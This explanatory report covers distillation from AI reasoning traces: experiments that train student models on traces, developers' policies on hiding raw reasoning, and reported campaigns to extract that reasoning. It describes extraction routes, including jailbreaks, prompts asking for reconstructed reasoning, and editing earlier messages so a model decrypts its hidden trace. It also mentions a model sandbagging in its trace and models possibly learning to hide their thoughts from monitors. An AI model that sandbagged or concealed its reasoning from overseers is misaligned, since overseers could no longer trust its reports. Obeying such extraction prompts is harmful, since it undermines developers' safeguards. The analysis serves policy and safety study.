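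The company also tested whether a student could do as well without a teacher. It trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model's own successful attempts. After more than 10,000 training steps, this model scored 47.0% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. The distilled model also led on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (62.1% to 55.0%), and on LiveCodeBench (57.2% to 40.2%).

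This was one reinforcement learning run on one base model, and a better training method might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training R1, though a company that copied another developer's traces wouldn't pay it.

A much smaller dataset can be enough for a capable student. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the AIME, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME score reached 56.7% when the researchers made the student keep working by inserting the word "Wait" where it would have stopped.

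AIME scores are noisy because the test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. Li and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 16.7%, three questions lower. The gain from 1,000 traces is still too large to dismiss as noise, especially since the other two tests also improved.

The researchers collected Gemini's traces for 59,000 questions and then selected 1,000 hard, varied ones, using trace length as one sign of difficulty. Training on a random 1,000 raised the AIME score to only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 raised it to 53.3%, little better than the selected set. An evaluator's test questions are also hard and varied by design, so a few thousand transcripts from an evaluation could be more useful to a competitor than the same number of ordinary conversations.

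Smaller students seem to need more traces. Guha and colleagues trained successive 7B models on growing public collections of traces and tested them on the 2025 AIME. Scores rose from 12.7% with 17,000 traces to 25.3% with 114,000, 38.7% with about a million and 53.3% with 1.2 million. The researchers also improved their choice of questions and changed the teacher, so the number of traces doesn't account for the whole rise.

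Their final model, OpenThinker3-7B, beat DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model by an average of 12.4 points over 12 tests. The largest lead they highlight, 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, is doubtful. They measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2% on that test, but DeepSeek reported 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's figure would cut the lead to under five points.

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 smaller experiments to find out what makes a good dataset. They found that collecting 16 responses to each question worked about as well as collecting one response to each of many more questions, so the repeated runs that evaluators use to get reliable scores are also useful for training. They also found that QwQ-32B was the best teacher. Students learned more from it than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 did better on most of the tests, by as much as 23 points on JEEBench. A competitor might therefore want traces from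 a model that isn't the developer's best.

### Does training teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student could already reason because its original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 traces only activated the ability. Li and colleagues have evidence that fits this. They trained eight models on 17,000 R1 traces, and seven improved noticeably, but the gains depended on what each model could do beforehand. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight tries at each, and traces helped it only marginally on those problems. In general, a student did about as well in one attempt as it had before training on traces when it was given between two and 16 attempts and only the best counted.

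*NaturalThoughts* (2025) argues instead that a teacher's traces can add ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning alone does not, and that later reinforcement learning can build on them. DeepSeek's results partly support this. Its 8B Llama student scored 50.4% on the 2024 AIME after training on 800,000 samples, so a large dataset may be able to teach reasoning that a small one can't activate.

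The two views differ on who would benefit from a leak. If a few thousand traces mostly activate existing ability, they would help a competitor that has a strong base model but lacks good reasoning training, and do little for one with a weak base model. A competitor that has already trained its own model to reason well would gain more from new methods than from extra examples of familiar ones.

### Structure and correctness

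In the 1,000-trace experiment, an automated grader judged only 53.6% of the traces to have correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the other traces because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Guha and colleagues found that no method of filtering out bad answers gave a significant improvement.

Li and colleagues tested this by damaging 4,618 correct traces in different ways and training a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For the wrong-answer version, they instead used 4,618 traces that had ended in a wrong answer. The table shows the average score on four mathematics tests.

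| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits randomised | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |
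| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Training on correct traces raised the student's average score by 12.1 points, from 54.2%. The paper prints 56.7% for the untrained student, but the four scores behind that figure average 54.2%. Training on traces with wrong answers produced about three-quarters of the 12.1-point gain, and training on traces with half their digits randomised produced more than 80% of it. Training on traces with their steps shuffled produced only about a sixth, even though every step was intact.

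The student trained on shuffled traces learned the style of reasoning but not the substance. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider. Longer responses weren't enough either, since the student trained on traces with two-thirds of their steps deleted wrote nine times as much as the untrained model and scored slightly worse. The useful part of a trace seems to be how each step follows from the last, with the model trying an approach, finding that it fails and choosing what to do instead.

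Wrong content removes up to a third of the gain, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling its effect minimal. When every digit was random, the student was useless, presumably because it had learned to write meaningless numbers. The tests also covered only mathematics, where a student can already do arithmetic and needs to learn when to apply it. In chemistry or biology, a false statement in a trace might teach the student a false fact. Traces from a poor teacher can also do harm even when their structure is intact. When Zhang and colleagues used traces from the 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, Qwen's JEEBench score fell from 28.3% to 19.7%.

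A developer who blacks out names, quantities or dangerous details before showing traces to an evaluator protects those details but probably leaves most of the training value, because the order of the reasoning stays intact. To make the traces much less useful to a student model, the developer would have to remove the connections between steps.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) tried a targeted form of this. They deleted sentences that strongly influence later parts of a trace, many of which make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, but kept the final answer. Students trained on the edited traces learned less. But a filter that removes planning could also remove evidence of sandbagging, such as the line "So choose C to be wrong" in the trace from Guan and colleagues.

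### Are traces the richest training signal?

A model's token probabilities contain more information than its text. At each position the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the text records only the one it chose. A student with access to the probabilities can also learn which alternatives the teacher nearly wrote. Instead of rewarding a single correct token, the training then minimises

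Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Ghita and Desai showed that a student needs only a small part of this information. Their main teacher, Qwen3-4B, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, but at 93% of positions the 15 most likely tokens held at least 99% of the probability. Students that learned from only those 15 did as well on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning as students that learned from the full vocabulary. With Nvidia's Nemotron models, 131 tokens were enough, but students that learned from 26 or fewer failed to end their reasoning properly.

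A developer that reveals only the top 15 probabilities at each step may therefore give away nearly as much as one that reveals them all. Ghita and Desai did not compare probabilities with plain text, so it is unclear how much better they are for training a student than an ordinary trace. Evaluators don't need the probabilities to read a model's reasoning, so a developer can leave them out with little effect on the evaluation.

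Agent logs are harder to rank. A student can learn from a log of commands and file edits as it would from a trace, by predicting each action from what came before. The computer's outputs would serve as context that the student doesn't have to predict. In programming, the actions already show much of the method, such as which file the agent opened, what it changed and what it did when the test failed. They omit the agent's reasons and the options it considered but rejected. A log without reasoning therefore probably teaches a student more than a final answer but less than the same log with its trace, though none of these experiments tested that. Evaluators usually have such logs already, so withholding the trace reduces the risk of distillation without eliminating it.

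A teacher can also grade the student's attempts without showing any of its own work. DeepSeek used its DeepSeek-V3 model this way while developing R1. V3 compared pairs of responses, judging each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a separate model that scored R1's helpfulness. A single grade contains far less information than a trace, but it applies to the student's own mistakes, and the student can keep trying for as long as it keeps improving.

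A student model trained on grades can learn to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek used helpfulness scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because using them for longer risked this problem. In mathematics, where software can check answers, the 32B comparison suggests that traces are a better start than pass-or-fail rewards. A competitor can use both, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models.

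### What distillation does not transfer

Traces teach a student how to work through problems much better than they teach it facts. DeepSeek's 1.5B student beat GPT-4o on MATH-500, by 83.9% to 74.6%, but lost to it on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, by 33.8% to 49.9%. Working carefully doesn't help much with a science question when the model lacks the relevant facts. Li and colleagues found that they could teach long reasoning by changing fewer than 5% of the student's parameters, a method that usually works poorly for teaching knowledge. A trace does reveal whatever facts the teacher writes in it, but a student would need a great many traces to cover a subject.

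The student doesn't pick up all of the teacher's traits either. QwQ followed instructions poorly, scoring 42.5% on a test where the Qwen student scored 78.7% before training on QwQ's traces. After training on 17,000 of them, the student still scored 75.8%. The training did lower its score on school mathematics in several languages, from 42.3% to 33.0%.

Hartman and colleagues note from earlier research that safety training often fails to carry over to the student too. A teacher may be trained to refuse to help with a weapon, but a set of mathematics traces contains no refusals for a student to imitate. Distillation could therefore spread a model's reasoning ability without its safeguards, which concerns the evaluator's government as well as the developer.

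Most student models also remain below their teacher. None of DeepSeek's six students matched R1 on the 2024 AIME, and the 70B student scored no higher than the 32B one, although the two came from different model families. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Copied traces could therefore help a competitor catch up without giving it the means to build a model beyond that frontier.

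Researchers have mostly experimented on small students, so it is uncertain how much reasoning traces would help a leading competitor. In the 2026 work, Hartman and colleagues used students with between 1 and 3 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues used 7 and 8 billion, and Ghita and Desai used up to 9 billion. R1 has 671 billion. A company with a model that large has probably done its own reinforcement learning, so it would gain less from traces on problems its model already solves. Traces would help it most with abilities where the foreign model is clearly ahead, and the company's government would most want its evaluators to examine those same abilities.

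## Which developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and why?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide their main commercial models' raw reasoning traces from ordinary customers, who can see a summary at most. For a time in early 2025, Anthropic and Google showed raw traces and only OpenAI hid them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models and read everything they write.

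### How the policies changed

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). In a section titled "Hiding the Chains of Thought", the company said it had decided not to show users the model's reasoning traces after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the traces. It acknowledged that this had disadvantages and, to compensate, taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer and gave users a model-written summary. OpenAI also published o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems as a demonstration, but these examples are far too few to train a competing model.

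When DeepSeek released R1 with open traces in January 2025, OpenAI was the exception in hiding its models' reasoning. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI's new o3-mini hid its reasoning, while R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview all made theirs available.

In February 2025 OpenAI began to show a more detailed account of o3-mini's reasoning. Until then users had seen only a high-level overview, which made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The new text was still not the raw trace. In a statement that iClarified reprinted, OpenAI said the model reviews its raw reasoning afterwards and removes unsafe content. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to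 work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes the company as saying it hides the raw trace because "it's hard to understand". OpenAI said it made the change because users wanted to see how the model reached its answers, but some users accused it of copying DeepSeek. The timing suggests that R1 had made it harder to justify hiding the reasoning, since customers could now get readable reasoning elsewhere.

Later that month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning visible "in raw form". In *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic argued that this would help users check answers and let researchers look for contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answers. It also warned that the reasoning might sound impersonal, contain half-formed ideas or fail to reflect what had led to the answer, and that attackers might study it to find ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic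 did not mention distillation in the main text. It called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider the question for later models.

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it began using a smaller model to summarise long reasoning traces. It said this was needed only about 5% of the time, because most traces were short enough to show in full. Customers who needed raw traces for "advanced prompt engineering" could ask its sales staff about a Developer Mode. AWS told its customers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning.

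Google withdrew its raw traces in two steps. It first removed them from the Gemini API but left them visible in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. In May 2025 it replaced them there with summaries and began offering summaries through the API. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, described both steps in *Massive Regression*, a thread of complaints on Google's developer forum.

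Anthropic has since tightened its policy the most. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, it sends an empty reasoning field unless the customer asks for a summary, and no setting on any model now returns the raw trace. Anthropic says the main benefit of the empty field is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. Customers who ask several recent models to write out their internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction".

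Anthropic and OpenAI also limit what customers can do with the encrypted reasoning they send back with each message. Anthropic found that a user who edited earlier parts of a conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. On several models, users with accounts opened since 31 August 2026 now lose the reasoning if they make such edits, and on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the rule covers every account. OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. It already discarded encrypted reasoning when a customer moved it to another organisation or a less capable model, and it describes these removals as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

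### What customers can read in late 2026

| Developer | What ordinary customers can read | Route to raw traces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary on request, sometimes only after verifying their organisation | None in its customer guide | Guide covering GPT-6.2, late 2026 |
| Anthropic | A summary, which newer models return only on request | Sales or account team, for Claude 4 | Current guide, late 2026; Claude 4 route, 2025 |
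| Google | A summary on request | None in its customer guide | Guide covering Gemini 2.5 and 3, September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Raw traces | Run the published weights | V4-Pro, 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Raw traces | Run the published weights | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 |
| Alibaba | Raw traces | Run the published weights | QwQ-32B, 2025 |

The entries for Moonshot and Alibaba, both Chinese companies, are based on older models, and either company may treat its newest models differently. Anthropic may not offer its Claude 4 arrangement for later models. The table omits xAI, the American maker of Grok, and Z.AI, another Chinese developer, because their current policies are unconfirmed.

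A company's policy can also differ between models. OpenAI publishes the weights of its gpt-oss model, and users in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, pointed out that this model gives full access to its reasoning.

Summaries vary in how much of the reasoning they keep. Zhang and colleagues estimated from token counts that GPT-5 mini's traces averaged about 3,200 tokens and its summaries about 690. Sometimes customers received no summary. A reply in another OpenAI forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, gave the company's internal position that such gaps were "known and expected" with o3, particularly when a request allowed the model to use tools. Tests of AI agents nearly always involve tools, so summaries were least reliable in the tests where evaluators would most want them. According to the same reply,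 OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 and planned to do the same for o3.

### Protection against distillation

In 2024 OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as a reason without elaborating. By 2026 both it and Anthropic explicitly named distillation. Anthropic says that copiers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that they especially want Claude's reasoning. It also warns that a model trained on Claude's outputs could acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

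Kilpatrick gave only product reasons for Google's change. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, pointed out in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that a competitor could use raw traces for distillation. The article itself argues that hiding them also serves as a "competitive moat". That is a plausible reading of Google's decision, but Google did not confirm it.

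The distillation risk applies to vetted evaluators as well as to the public. Vetting gives the developer someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make a leaked transcript less useful for training.

### Harmful and private content

A model's reasoning may contain something dangerous even when its answer is harmless. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic encrypted only the parts of a trace that dealt with subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks or dangerous weapons and had a high potential for harm. Anthropic then told the user that the rest of the trace was unavailable. The model could still use the encrypted parts to reach its answer. Anthropic expected to encrypt reasoning only rarely.

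Traces can also contain private material. Zhang and colleagues mention personal information, undisclosed safety policies and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message). On Anthropic's most recent models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic cites privacy as one reason for this rule. Without it, somebody who shared a transcript might pass on private details that they could not see.

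Neither concern is a good reason to withhold traces from a vetted evaluator. Someone testing whether a model can help make a weapon needs to read the kind of passages that Anthropic hid from Claude 3.7's users, and must already protect the rest of the test just as carefully. The evaluator has usually invented any personal details in a test. System prompts and safety policies may be confidential, but the developer can cover them in the same agreement as everything else. Privacy becomes a serious obstacle if the evaluator wants traces from real users' conversations.

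### Keeping traces informative

In the o1 announcement, OpenAI also argued that hiding traces would help it monitor its models. It wanted to be able to check traces for signs that the model was manipulating the user, for example. This required the model to be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form", so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow company policy or please users. An untrained trace might contain text that OpenAI did not want users to see, and hiding the trace let OpenAI leave that text in. The company's researchers later described the trace as a "private space" in which training does not punish the model for what it thinks.

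Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a partial counterexample. Anthropic showed the model's reasoning to everyone without applying its usual character training to it, and accepted that some users would find this frustrating. A developer can therefore publish reasoning without that training if it is willing to accept complaints and embarrassing screenshots. Anthropic also raised a concern, which it called much more speculative, that a model might learn during training that its thoughts would be shown and start hiding some of them.

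A vetted evaluator adds little to the pressure to clean up traces, because evaluators don't need the text to be polite. OpenAI wants to leave traces untrained so that somebody can monitor the model, and that argument favours giving evaluators access. The danger is that an evaluator reports a troubling passage and the developer then trains the model not to write such things, which would make later traces less informative for everyone, including the developer.

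The remaining reasons concern the general public. Raw traces are long and confusing, few people read them, and leaving them out makes a service feel faster. These reasons don't matter much to an evaluator. Attackers might also learn from a trace how to defeat a model's safeguards, but an evaluator testing those safeguards would want the same information.

The risk of distillation explains the current policies better than the other reasons do. Developers can remove harmful passages individually, as Anthropic once did, so those passages don't require them to hide everything. A wish to keep traces untrained could explain why the public sees only summaries, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted the handling of encrypted reasoning that customers can't read. Privacy accounts for some of those restrictions, but the rule against editing earlier messages makes sense mainly as a defence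 against copying. Concern about distillation also fits OpenAI's decision to let anyone read the reasoning of gpt-oss, a model it has already given away.

### What users and researchers lose

Programmers were the loudest critics of Google's change. They had used Gemini's raw traces to find out why a prompt failed, and one wrote in *Massive Regression* that the traces were "almost required to configure prompts to one's exact liking". Another told Google that no improvement to the summaries could replace the raw traces. VentureBeat quotes a developer who had to guess why the model failed and got stuck in "incredibly frustrating, repetitive loops". It also quotes one who had relied on the traces to adjust multi-step agents.

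Google conceded much of this. In one reply in *Massive Regression*, it accepted that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. Kilpatrick wrote that the value of raw traces was clear and that bringing them back to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He defended the change in the Gemini app, saying that very few people read the raw traces there. He also said that raw traces might become a "critical requirement" as models did more of their work while reasoning. In September 2026, Google still offered only summaries in its developer guide, and it advised developers to study them when a model gave an unexpected answer.

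OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also charge customers for the full trace, even when they show only a summary or nothing. The programmer Simon Willison complained about paying for hidden text when o1 came out, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. The companies report how many tokens the model used, but customers can't check the number without the full text.

A user who writes as 0o_MrPatrick_o0 discovered the policy by accident after opening the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had saved on the user's own computer. *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary* reports that where the user expected to find the model's reasoning, there was only a 600-character encrypted signature.

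Besides summaries, Anthropic now offers short progress updates, in which some models tell the user what they have just found and what they will do next. These help users follow a long task, but they give evaluators a poor substitute for the full reasoning. The model writes them for an audience, and a model that was cheating or holding back would have little reason to mention it there.

Outside researchers lose the ability to study the best models' reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI compared its own models' traces with those of outside models that gave access to their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was ten months old, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. None was from Google. A university or foreign institute without special access is unlikely to have a better choice of models than OpenAI did. Much of the public evidence about how far people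 can trust traces therefore comes from older models, open models, or developers studying their own models.

Kambhampati doubts that this is much of a loss. He and his co-authors argue that a trace can look like a person's rough working without serving the same purpose, so it may not explain the answer. He told VentureBeat that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. He also suggested, cynically, that OpenAI originally hid its traces because people would have noticed how incoherent they were. He thinks summaries are easier to follow but may be no more accurate, just as a teacher may solve a problem after many false starts and then show the class a tidier solution.

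These are good reasons for an ordinary user not to take a trace at face value. They matter less to an evaluator, who can have another AI model read the 30 pages and test whether doing so helps it detect misbehaviour more often, as it did in METR's experiment with GPT-5.

### Why open-weight developers cannot hide traces

OpenAI and Anthropic can hide traces because their models run on computers that they or their partners control, so their software can encrypt the reasoning before it reaches the customer. When a developer publishes the weights, the user runs the model with software of their choice and can save every token. Encryption wouldn't help, because the model needs the earlier tokens in readable form to produce the next one, and those tokens would be on the user's computer.

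An open-weight developer could still hide traces on its own website, but readers could see them by running the model elsewhere. The only effective options would be to keep the weights private or to train the model to reason in a way that people can't follow. Training it that way would also make it harder for the developer to find the model's faults.

Openness exposes these developers to distillation, since anyone can train another model on their traces, as Guha and colleagues did with those of QwQ-32B. But it can also win customers. VentureBeat saw Google's change as an opening for R1 and QwQ-32B, since a company that needs to inspect a model's reasoning may accept a somewhat weaker model to do so. Researchers who can't get raw traces from the leading American models study open models instead, and the developers of those models benefit from what the researchers learn.

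A developer that is behind also risks less by showing its traces, because a competitor with a stronger model has little to gain from them. If a Chinese company took the lead, its competitors would have more to gain from its traces, so it would have the same reason to hide them that OpenAI has now. To hide them, it would have to stop publishing its weights.

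## What is known about reported cases of distillation from reasoning traces?

American developers and the US government have accused at least six Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones. Most of the material they describe is ordinary output, such as answers, code and records of tool use. Some of it is reasoning that a model wrote out on request, and a few campaigns tried to obtain hidden reasoning traces. The accusers have kept most of their evidence private. They describe fraudulent accounts and resellers rather than leaks from evaluators.

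### The first accusations against DeepSeek

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024, and believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" but did not present any.

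These statements were about outputs in general. OpenAI already hid its models' raw reasoning, so a customer who saved every response from OpenAI in those months would have had answers and, at most, summaries of the reasoning.

OpenAI made a more specific accusation in February 2026, this time against DeepSeek's own employees. According to the online journal Just Security, it told the House Select Committee on China that they had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Again, those outputs may not have included reasoning traces.

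DeepSeek told reviewers for the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. In material accompanying the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly.

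An experimental model called R1-Zero makes the denial more believable. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, without examples of reasoning to imitate, and it still learned to reason at length. So DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's traces to build a reasoning model, though it could have used some anyway.

### Campaigns that sought reasoning

Google was the first large developer to describe an attack aimed specifically at reasoning traces. In February 2026 its Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. To Google, the range of questions suggested that the operators, whom it did not name, wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems detected the campaign as it happened and protected the traces, so the attempt may have failed.

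Anthropic published a longer report the same month, accusing three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic | Attempts to obtain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading, politically safe answers | Asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer |
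| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | None described |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the 16 million exchanges, and Anthropic describes its campaign as an effort to copy coding and tool use. The two companies that Anthropic accuses of seeking written-out reasoning or traces accounted for at most about 3.5 million exchanges, and Anthropic does not estimate how many of those sought either. Just Security does not make this distinction in its summary, which describes all 16 million exchanges as serving to extract Claude's reasoning and agentic behaviour.

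DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. The result would not have been Claude's raw trace. An explanation written afterwards can leave out every false start, but it still connects one step to the next, so it could help to train a student model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 traces to improve a capable student.

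DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, which gave it a reward signal for reinforcement learning. Grading can produce reasoning as well as scores. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that copiers can ask a model to explain its grading in full, including how it identifies errors and weighs different factors. Anthropic does not say whether DeepSeek asked for such explanations or only for scores.

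Moonshot tried more directly to reconstruct the traces, but only in a later phase of its campaign. Anthropic does not disclose how much Moonshot recovered or how closely the reconstructions matched the originals.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in linking each campaign to a company. It relied on IP addresses, details attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

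To get around Anthropic's restrictions, the companies bought access from resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Single requests often looked harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times. In some requests, the companies asked for new tasks to train a model on, rather than answers or reasoning.

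OpenAI has since reported a campaign aimed entirely at hidden reasoning. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, it traced the activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models to bring out the protected reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or access its databases or stored conversations. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", an inference about what the operators meant to do with the text.

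### The US government's advisory

In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (requests designed to defeat a model's safeguards) to extract American models' abilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Kratsios later accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates that accusation to June, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* to July.

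The US government's most detailed statement is a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published on 8 September 2026. The agencies allege that six companies took billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and that this copying is the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

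| Company | Period | Some of the American models named | Abilities copied, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Legal work, agents, writing with chain-of-thought drafts |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics, software engineering |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service |
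| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding, agents |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

The entry for Z.AI's abilities comes from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies list extracting chain-of-thought reasoning among the companies' advanced tactics, along with software that switches routes when a developer blocks one. They also describe DeepSeek's requests for imagined reasoning. Their charge against MiniMax goes further than Anthropic's, which did not mention reasoning traces.

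The dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including all four Claude models, came out after R1's release in January 2025. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after that period ended. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025.

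The other four models on the list are versions of GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model. The list therefore contains no American reasoning model that DeepSeek could have used to build the original R1, not even OpenAI's o1, the obvious candidate. DeepSeek could have asked GPT-4o to explain its steps, but that would have been a much weaker source of reasoning.

Moonshot's list has problems too. It includes a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and it counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat the advisory as a precise record of which models were distilled from which.

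Both companies' lists include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed its raw reasoning to every customer. Someone who had obtained an account under false pretences could have saved real traces from that model without any trick. This is probably the easiest way either company could have collected raw traces from Claude. But the lists give only the names of models and abilities, so they don't show whether either company did this.

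The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, to share intelligence with one another and with cloud companies, and to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected copiers. SecureWorld lists possible alterations, including shallower reasoning, a different but equally correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. The agencies want developers to alter responses without telling the customer, because a copier who knew would look for another route, but they say developers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

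The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that developers would give worse answers to people they suspect without proof. An innocent customer would have no way of finding out.

### Chinese replies and the argument over how much distillation explains

None of the six companies responded when journalists asked about the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had already dismissed the White House's April claim as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

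At a private meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to intellectual property theft, an American official told Reuters. According to the official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

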